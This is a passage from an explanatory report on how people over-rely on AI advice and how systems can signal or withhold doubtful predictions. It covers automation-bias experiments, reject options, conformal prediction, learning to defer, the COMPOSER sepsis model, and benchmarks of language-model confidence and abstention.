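| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating on a scale of 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the doctors' own choices made the labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To notice this, a doctor had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. That was difficult because the average doctor left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

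This can't be the whole explanation, because the labels also influenced ratings of the useless drug. With that drug, 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctors did, so the treatment choices created no such pattern. Doctors also rated the drug's effect on "highly sensitive" patients close to 70 in both experiments. They may have judged it by how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

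Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors knew nothing about the invented disease, and so may have sensibly deferred to a system they assumed someone had tested. That would justify following the labels at first, but it justifies the ratings less well, because the doctors gave those after seeing 60 outcomes. Members of the public made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task that did not stress that the labels came from an AI, so the problem may lie in how people learn from labels of any kind.

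### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Doctors often miss a model's individual errors even when the case contains enough evidence to reveal them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

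*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The chatbot's altered answer suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never received.

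Physicians given accurate chatbot advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice had no effect on the three cases without errors, it lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

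The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), trained physicians facing similar errors scored 7.6 points higher when they saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a warning light for each case. This suggests they could find more errors when shown where to look.

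Experience seems to help, though not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, but that study included only 11 experienced doctors.

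In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people reviewed a system's predictions of how well others had performed. They adjusted the predictions with the largest errors less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

An operator who ignores all advice will also avoid being misled. Liu reanalysed a study in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin cases. When the AI was wrong, they kept 85% of their correct answers, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction only 10% of the time. Their resistance to wrong advice is therefore poor evidence that they could recognise it.

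### How the label "AI" changes corrections

None of these experiments shows whether people would have treated the same advice differently if it had come from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a human colleague or an AI, and a checklist showing which of the exercise's five parts were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the suggested mark was three points too harsh or too lenient.

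When a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. They ended up 1.59 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.39 for those who thought it came from a colleague. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no significant difference.

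Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. They asked the teachers about the grader's ability after the marking, and estimate that these perceptions account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

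### Why people miss failures

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number or answer they saw earlier. Both sources anchored teachers strongly in the marking experiment, since teachers ended up well short of the fair mark even when they thought a colleague had made the error. Anchoring on early advice can't be the main problem in the heart-sound experiment, because participants who answered before seeing the advice did no better overall. Many times, they answered correctly and then gave up that answer after seeing the advice.

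Operators may also search for less evidence once they have seen an answer. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In the drug experiments, the labels influenced which patients the doctors treated, and therefore what the doctors could learn. But a failure to search doesn't explain why participants in the heart-sound experiment abandoned correct answers they had reached by listening to the recording.

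Rare errors can make operators less vigilant because checking seldom seems worthwhile. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and each check takes two minutes, an operator who checks every case spends an average of 200 minutes for each error found. If the error rate rises to 10%, that falls to 20 minutes, but an operator who has stopped checking won't discover the change. Holland and Neyedli's results fit this account, since early reliability led to lasting trust. The heart-sound experiment is a weak test of this account because participants saw only ten cases before errors became common.

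A decline is hard to detect without feedback, but feedback isn't always enough. The doctors in the drug experiments saw every outcome and still misjudged the labels. The students who classified ships did better, perhaps because having to estimate the aid's reliability after each case encouraged them to keep track of it.

A stated accuracy figure can keep influencing operators after it stops being true, and it may be wrong from the first day in a new setting. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI detected 97% of abnormal sounds, correctly cleared 89% of normal ones, and was 96% accurate overall. Those figures are consistent only if about 88% of the test recordings were abnormal. In the experiment, half the recordings were abnormal, so an AI with the stated detection rates would have been 93% accurate.

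These mechanisms can produce the same wrong answer, and each experiment isolates at most some of them.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Feedback after each case | What they can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | Whether participants answered before seeing the advice | No | Lack of feedback from belief in the 96% figure |
| Planted errors | Whether the advice contained errors | No | Anchoring from reduced search |
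| Drug experiments | Whether the drug worked | Yes | Deference to an AI from trust in any label |
| Marking | Source of the mark and direction of the error | No | Inattention from reluctance to correct an AI |
| Orange and blue images | Whether reliability rose or fell | Yes | Lower vigilance from a lasting first impression |

Researchers could separate the two explanations for the heart-sound results by repeating the experiment with four groups. Two groups would be told the 96% accuracy figure and two would not. One group in each pair would also learn the right answer after every recording. If the accuracy figure is the main cause, participants who are never told it should lose less confidence in themselves and override more of the wrong recommendations, even without feedback.

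## How can a system tell that a case is beyond it?

As the heart-sound experiment showed, operators often fail to notice when a model becomes less reliable. A system can help by warning them when its advice is doubtful, or by withholding that advice. The right method depends on why the advice is doubtful.

An ambiguous case resembles the training data but fits more than one answer. For instance, it may be that only half of the training patients with the same test results had the disease. An out-of-distribution case is unlike the training data, such as a child's scan given to a model trained on adults. Drift is a gradual change in the whole stream of cases. For example, a hospital's patients may get older over several years without any one of them looking unusual.

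Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* why more training data often fails to resolve ambiguous cases. The inputs may lack the information that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones, or the model may be too simple to capture the pattern. Unfamiliar cases have other causes, including rare situations, broken sensors and inputs designed to fool the model.

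### What a confidence score measures

A typical classifier scores each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Many systems display the highest probability as a confidence score, which shows how strongly the inputs favour one label over the others. This score works well for ambiguous cases. If half of similar patients had the disease, a well-calibrated model gives a probability of about 50%, and the operator can see that the diagnosis is uncertain.

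The score is a much weaker guide to whether a case resembles the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. The model has learned how cats and dogs differ, but not what they have in common.

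An unusual input can even raise the score. Suppose a model calculates the log odds of a disease as *x* − 3, where *x* is a blood value that ranged from 0 to 6 in the training data. A patient with a value of 3 gets a probability of 50%. If someone mistypes 3.0 as 30, the log odds become 27 and the probability rises above 99.999%.

Confidence scores are also a poor guide to drift. Each score describes one case, and scores can stay high while the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

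### Referring doubtful cases to a person

The simplest form of abstention sets a threshold for the confidence score. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Let an error cost 1, a right answer cost 0 and a referral to a person cost *c*. If the model's top probability is *p*, the expected cost of answering is 1 − *p*. Referral is cheaper when *c* is less than 1 − *p*, which gives Chow's rule:

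refer the case if *p* < 1 − *c*

If a specialist's review costs £20 and an error costs £400, *c* is 0.05 and the model should refer every case whose top probability, *p*, is below 95%. If *c* is 0.2, the threshold falls to 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the model then needs to determine only whether *p* is above 80%, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

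One of the two possible mistakes is often worse than the other. In the earlier example, where missing a condition was nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the best policy was to treat everyone with a risk above 10%. If the doctor can also refer patients, and a referral is half as bad as a needless treatment, referral is the best choice at risks between about 6% and 50%.

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If answers with a stated probability of 90% are right only 70% of the time, a model with *c* = 0.2 will answer cases it should refer. Under the rule, a model will also answer unfamiliar cases that happen to get a high score.

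### Detecting unfamiliar cases

To detect out-of-distribution cases, a system can measure how far each new case lies from the training cases. A common method uses a neural network's features, the numbers it computes from an input just before choosing a label. The developer calculates the average features for each label, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new case with features *z*, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a label's average is:

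*d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

The system finds the nearest label and flags the case if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as one that only 1% of training cases exceed.

Suppose the features are height and weight, with a correlation of 0.7. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both is at a distance of 1.6. A patient who is equally tall but 1.5 standard deviations below average in weight is at a distance of 3.9, because tall people are rarely that light, even though neither measurement is very unusual by itself.

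Another method is to train several models on the same task from different random starting points. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar cases but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a warning sign. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. In the chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, for example, all eight models were wrong about the same 42 patients.

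Li and colleagues argue that none of these methods directly tests whether a case comes from a different source. They trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then checked whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC, here the chance that a random dog gets a larger distance than a random familiar image, was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its training had not required the model to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

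In tests with larger models, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that were best for spotting one kind of unfamiliar image made it harder to spot others, so a developer who doesn't know which kind will turn up can't choose the features in advance.

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't catch everything. Simple rules can also help by stopping a child's record or a blood value of 30 before it reaches the model. Hendrickx and colleagues note that developers can add such a filter to any type of existing model. A flag doesn't prove that the advice is wrong, since a model may correctly read a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

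### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, and chooses the set so that it contains the right label at a specified rate, such as 90%. The developer needs calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that were not part of the model's training data. With 99 of them and a permitted error rate of 10%, the method works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. The result is large when the model did badly.
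2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For each new case, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains only the first diagnosis. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.38 and 0.17, the set contains two, and the operator can see that the model does not clearly favor one diagnosis. With a stricter threshold of 0.50, the same case would produce an empty set. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* uses the method to predict whether patients with sepsis will die quickly, stay ill or recover, and its sets can contain one, several or none of these outcomes.

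The 90% figure comes from an argument about ranks. If we knew the right label for a new case, we could calculate the same result for it and sort it with the other 99. If all 100 cases come from the same population, the new one is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right label. The argument holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

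The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to each kind of case. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 846 of 900 adults but only 54 of 100 children. The overall rate is 90%, yet the sets miss the right label for almost half the children. Single-label sets, which operators may trust most, can also be less reliable than average. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain one label and all 100 failures are in that group, those labels are right only 83% of the time. Developers can reduce the first problem by calculating a separate threshold for each group. The sepsis study used a separate threshold for each outcome.

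The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Suppose a hospital lends its model to a clinic where the right label gets a probability below 0.30 in a quarter of cases. The sets will then contain the right label only 75% of the time, and nothing on the screen will show this. The sepsis study describes the guarantee as covering samples "that differ from the training data", but it covers only new patients from the same population. The clinic would need its own calibration cases.

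### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Abstention can lower a model's error rate while increasing the total errors made by the model and its operator. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and refers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of its errors, to an operator. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5% on the 800 cases it keeps. But if the operator also finds the referred cases difficult and gets 70 of them wrong, total errors rise from 100 to 110.

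Learning to defer avoids this by comparing the model with the person. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 by making human experts' decisions part of the cost that training minimises. In its simplest form, the system hands over a case when the person is likelier than the model to be right on it, whether or not the model is unsure. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general cost:

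cost of deferring = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here α is the weight on the expert's errors and β is the cost of consulting the expert. The table compares this approach with Chow's rule, with *c* = 0.2, α = 1 and β = 0.02.

| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | Refer | Defer |
| 70% | 60% | Refer | Model decides |
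| 90% | 97% | Model decides | Defer |
| 90% | 85% | Model decides | Model decides |

The system has to learn from past cases where the person is strong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides who should handle each case. One way to do this is to add "defer" to the list of labels and minimise this loss:

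loss = −log *p*(correct label) − *e* × log *p*(defer)

The value of *e* is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise, so the system learns to defer on the kinds of cases that the expert usually gets right. Suppose that, among patients with certain inputs, 70% have a disease and the expert diagnoses 90% correctly. Training then pushes the probabilities of "disease", "no disease" and "defer" towards the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9. "Defer" is the largest, so the system defers to the expert. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, "disease" would be the largest and the system would predict it.

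CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research, applies the idea to medical images without retraining the diagnostic model. It learns from past cases with a recorded confidence score from the model, a clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the model and defers new cases in that range to clinicians. On a large set of anonymised UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual clinical procedure, without missing more cancers.

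Google DeepMind describes these as hypothetical settings. The clinicians read the mammograms during ordinary work and might perform differently if they saw only the cases a system passed to them. CoDoC also depends on the model's confidence score, so it can't tell that an image is unfamiliar if the score falls in the range that CoDoC leaves to the model.

Good data on human performance are scarce. If someone is right about 80% of the time on a type of case, estimating that accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases with known outcomes, all decided without seeing the model's advice. Once the system handles some cases alone, it stops collecting evidence about how people would have done on them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on training with missing expert judgements and on experts who vary over time.

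### A sepsis model that can withhold its prediction

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it, marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). Every hour it condenses 40 clinical variables, such as heart rate and laboratory results, into a shorter list of numbers. It compares these with two stored sets of examples, one with sepsis and one without, and calculates what share of each set is at least as unusual as the new patient. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER gives no risk score.

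Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored examples by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted the outcome. "Indeterminate" therefore means something like "unlike the patients for whom COMPOSER works well", which is more useful to a clinician than "unlike the average patient". If the examples had been chosen at random, one would expect COMPOSER to flag no more than about 5% of hourly readings from similar patients. It actually flagged about 20% of readings from patients without sepsis and 8% from patients with it.

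COMPOSER also raised far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, but the two handled old measurements differently, so abstention may not explain the whole improvement. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what clinicians should do differently for an indeterminate patient than for a low-risk one. They suggest separating the reasons for an indeterminate result, so that too much missing data might prompt a recommendation for more tests.

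*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego, comparing 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before its introduction with 1,152 from 145 days afterwards. Alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Nurses each received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and responded to over half by indicating that they would notify a doctor immediately.

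| Outcome | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the recommended set of treatment steps | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths over five months. This result depends heavily on the statistical model that produced the expected figure. Mortality fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, which could easily be due to chance, and the rest of the estimated benefit comes from the model's forecast that mortality would have risen. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals but not at the other.

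Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same period and did not examine harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis. They also did not test a version of COMPOSER that always gave a score, so the study can't show how much the "indeterminate" label contributed.

### How accurate is a language model's stated confidence?

A developer can ask a language model to state how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for exact words from famous books, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain date. The models were graded by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer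 and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while a right one scores 0.01.

A lower Brier score is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% each time gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Accuracy was an imperfect guide to the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, yet a human volunteer who answered 70.5% correctly scored almost the same, at 0.105.

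The Brier score rewards both calibration and accuracy, so a model can get a low (good) score without being well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, was underconfident on all four types of question. All 15 models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

A more recent model was badly overconfident on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate each chance. They removed unsuitable problems, which left 87. The model's estimates for these averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have had by stating 50% every time.

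The model settled nine open conjectures, a considerable achievement, and its estimates helped to identify which ones it would settle. It settled four of the 17 problems that it gave at least a 75% chance of settling, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. But applying Chow's rule literally, with *c* = 0.2, would have left the model to work alone on nine problems, of which it settled only three.

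The overconfidence probably looked worse than it was because the model listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more, which favoured those it had overrated. An organisation could correct for overconfidence by checking how often answers at each stated confidence level are right and setting its threshold accordingly, but it would have to repeat the check for each model and type of task.

### Do language models decline questions they can't answer?

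A question may have no answer, or it may have one that the model doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mostly tested the first kind, using 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Models often gave definite answers to these questions, and larger models did hardly any better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were based on.

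*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often carry internal signs that a problem has no solution, yet answer it anyway. This suggests that some failures to abstain come from how the model produces its answer rather than from a lack of relevant information inside the model. The paper tested models from 2025 or earlier.

Models differ widely in how often they decline when they lack knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest instead of declining or answering in part. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, more often than it was right. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to 26% of the rest.

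Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrong. Only about 13% of its definite answers are wrong, but among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

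An operator judging a model that can decline questions needs to know both its accuracy and its rate of wrong answers. A model that declined every question would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless.

Standard training encourages guessing, because a model rewarded only for right answers gains nothing by abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward, such as 0.8, for a safe option like "I don't know". With a reward of 0.8, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of success is below 80%, which is Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2.

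In practice, ordinary training with these rewards can produce a model that always abstains. As one outcome becomes nearly certain, the signal that could shift the model towards a different one fades to almost nothing. Arora and colleagues instead maximise:

(1 − *r*) × log(probability of success) + *r* × log(1 − probability of error)

The model receives a reward of *r* for falling back. If success becomes very unlikely, the first term falls steeply, which keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious version cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the ordinary version never abstained, the share of definite answers that were right rose from about a fifth to two-thirds. The experiments used small models and tasks with checkable outcomes, so it is less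 clear how well the method would work for advice whose quality is hard to judge.

### Monitoring for drift

To detect drift, an organisation has to compare recent cases with earlier ones. It can track several things, and each has a blind spot.

| What to track | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or the number of zeros | New kinds of cases and broken data feeds | A change in how inputs relate to outcomes |
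| Share of cases that the system flags as unfamiliar | A population moving away from the training data | A change in how inputs relate to outcomes |
| Answers to a fixed set of test cases | Faulty software | A change in the population |
| Errors in a random sample of recent cases | Any substantial loss of accuracy | Small losses, until the sample is large enough |

Counting zeros might have exposed the database fault at the Allegheny County hotline, and testing the AI on a fixed set of recordings would have exposed a failure like the one in the heart-sound experiment. Neither check would help if a new treatment halved the risk for patients whose records looked the same as before. The model would overestimate their risk, and the error would show only in their outcomes.

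Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results to trigger action, such as retraining the model on local patients. If COMPOSER normally flags 200 of 1,000 readings a week as indeterminate, and the readings are independent, chance alone would rarely take the number outside about 160 to 240. Readings from the same patient tend to be alike, so the hospital would need to use its own records to set a wider range.

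Small losses of accuracy are easier to detect if evidence accumulates from week to week. Suppose a hospital checks 100 random cases a week and normally finds ten errors. It can keep a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors this week − 12.5)

While the model stays 90% accurate, the total stays close to zero. If accuracy falls to 85%, the total rises by about 2.5 a week and typically passes 10 after about five weeks. A rule triggered only by a single week with 20 or more errors would take about twice as long. The hospital also has to check cases where operators accepted the advice, because checking only overrides would miss every error that nobody noticed.

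## Do confidence scores and explanations help people judge advice?

Once a system can estimate when its advice is doubtful, designers must decide what to show the operator. They usually choose a confidence score, a short list of likely answers, a notice that the system has declined to answer, or an explanation. All of these can change how often operators agree with the model, but it is harder to make operators better at telling right advice from wrong.

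Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *A* the share of its right answers that operators follow, and *R* the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Then:

accuracy of the pair = *m* × *A* + (1 − *m*) × *R*

Suppose operators follow 80% of right advice (*A*) and correct 50% of wrong advice (*R*). A new display makes them more trusting, so they follow 90% and correct only 20%. If the model is right in 90% of cases, their joint accuracy with the model rises from 77% to 83%. If the model is right in 60% of cases, it falls from 68% to 62%. The operators judge advice equally well in both cases, so an experiment has to report *A* and *R* separately to show whether a display improves their judgment.

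### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict from census data whether someone had a high income. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its advice more when confidence was high and less when it was low. But seeing the confidence didn't make their predictions more accurate, probably because they had little information that the model lacked, and the same cases were difficult for both.

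Operators can infer from a low score that the advice may be wrong, but not that their own answer is better. To use the score well, they would also need to know their own accuracy on such cases.

People can also misread a calibrated probability. In the earlier example, the doctor should treat at any risk above 10%, but may see a 15% risk as a reason not to treat, because the patient is probably healthy.

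A score can also reflect information the operator already has, as it did for the radiologists who read the same X-rays as the AI. A score that is calibrated across all patients may not be calibrated for the patients whose X-rays a particular radiologist already finds suspicious.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with other displays on two tasks. One task was to find the missing panel of a visual pattern, and the other was to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 participants, who each answered ten questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

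| Task and display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, answer with AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, answer with expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
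| LSAT, answer with AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the LSAT questions, participants who saw probabilities corrected more wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's answer, but they also rejected more right ones, so their accuracy was about the same. On the puzzles, participants who saw probabilities made the most corrections, but the differences between displays could have been due to chance.

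Participants did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have followed more of the AI's right advice than participants did (95.0% instead of 75.8%) but corrected fewer of its wrong answers (31.2% instead of 37.5%). The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

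Operators may find a cruder signal easier to use. In the trial of behavioural nudges described earlier, physicians did better when they saw a warning light for each case along with the chatbot's general accuracy. The trial combined the two, so it can't show which helped.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists the answers that the model can't rule out, so a longer list signals a harder case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this variation in length. Some participants saw sets whose length varied with the model's uncertainty, while others saw fixed-length lists guaranteed to contain the right answer at the same rate. Participants were more accurate with the varying sets.

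Prediction sets are more helpful than a single answer only in some cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that for easy images, people did no better with sets than with the model's top answer, and sometimes did worse. This makes sense because the top answer is usually right on an easy image, and a list only adds wrong alternatives. Sets helped most with out-of-distribution images, especially when the sets were short. The statistical guarantee behind a set doesn't cover these images, but a person may still recognise the right label among a few candidates.

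Designers must also decide whether operators may choose an answer that isn't on the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested both versions with 2,751 participants. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could choose other answers.

Suppose the model's list of possible answers omits the right one in 50 of 1,000 cases. Operators who are free to choose an answer outside the list do so 80 times, including in 20 of those 50 cases. They can correct at most 20 errors, and the other 60 choices must be wrong because the right answer was on the list. But participants in an image-labelling experiment have only the image to go on, whereas a doctor who knows a decisive fact that the model lacks would need a way to choose an answer outside the list.

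### Notices that the model has abstained

When a system refers a case to a person, it can show or hide its uncertain prediction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) used images from wildlife conservation to test whether it matters if participants see the AI's prediction and if they are told that it deferred the case to them. Participants did significantly better when they were told about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

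One likely reason is that people anchor on even a doubtful answer. Having an answer may also stop people from admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any question. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated participants' willingness to decline, whether they asked for the advice or it appeared unrequested. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

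These results favour hiding predictions that are probably wrong. They are less informative about predictions that are uncertain but still better than the operator's own guess. If a model is right in 65% of the cases it refers and the operator would be right in 50%, hiding its predictions deprives the operator of useful evidence. As with COMPOSER's indeterminate results, the operator also needs to know why the system abstained.

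### Explanations that raise agreement

An explanation can be a heatmap that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model, a set of feature weights that show how far each input pushed the prediction up or down, or a written rationale that gives reasons in ordinary language. Designers have long hoped that seeing a model's bad reasons would help people notice when its advice is bad.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. Participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered LSAT questions, tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each had room to correct the other. Participants did no better when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, but they were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right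 or wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models. For example, one was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

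| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
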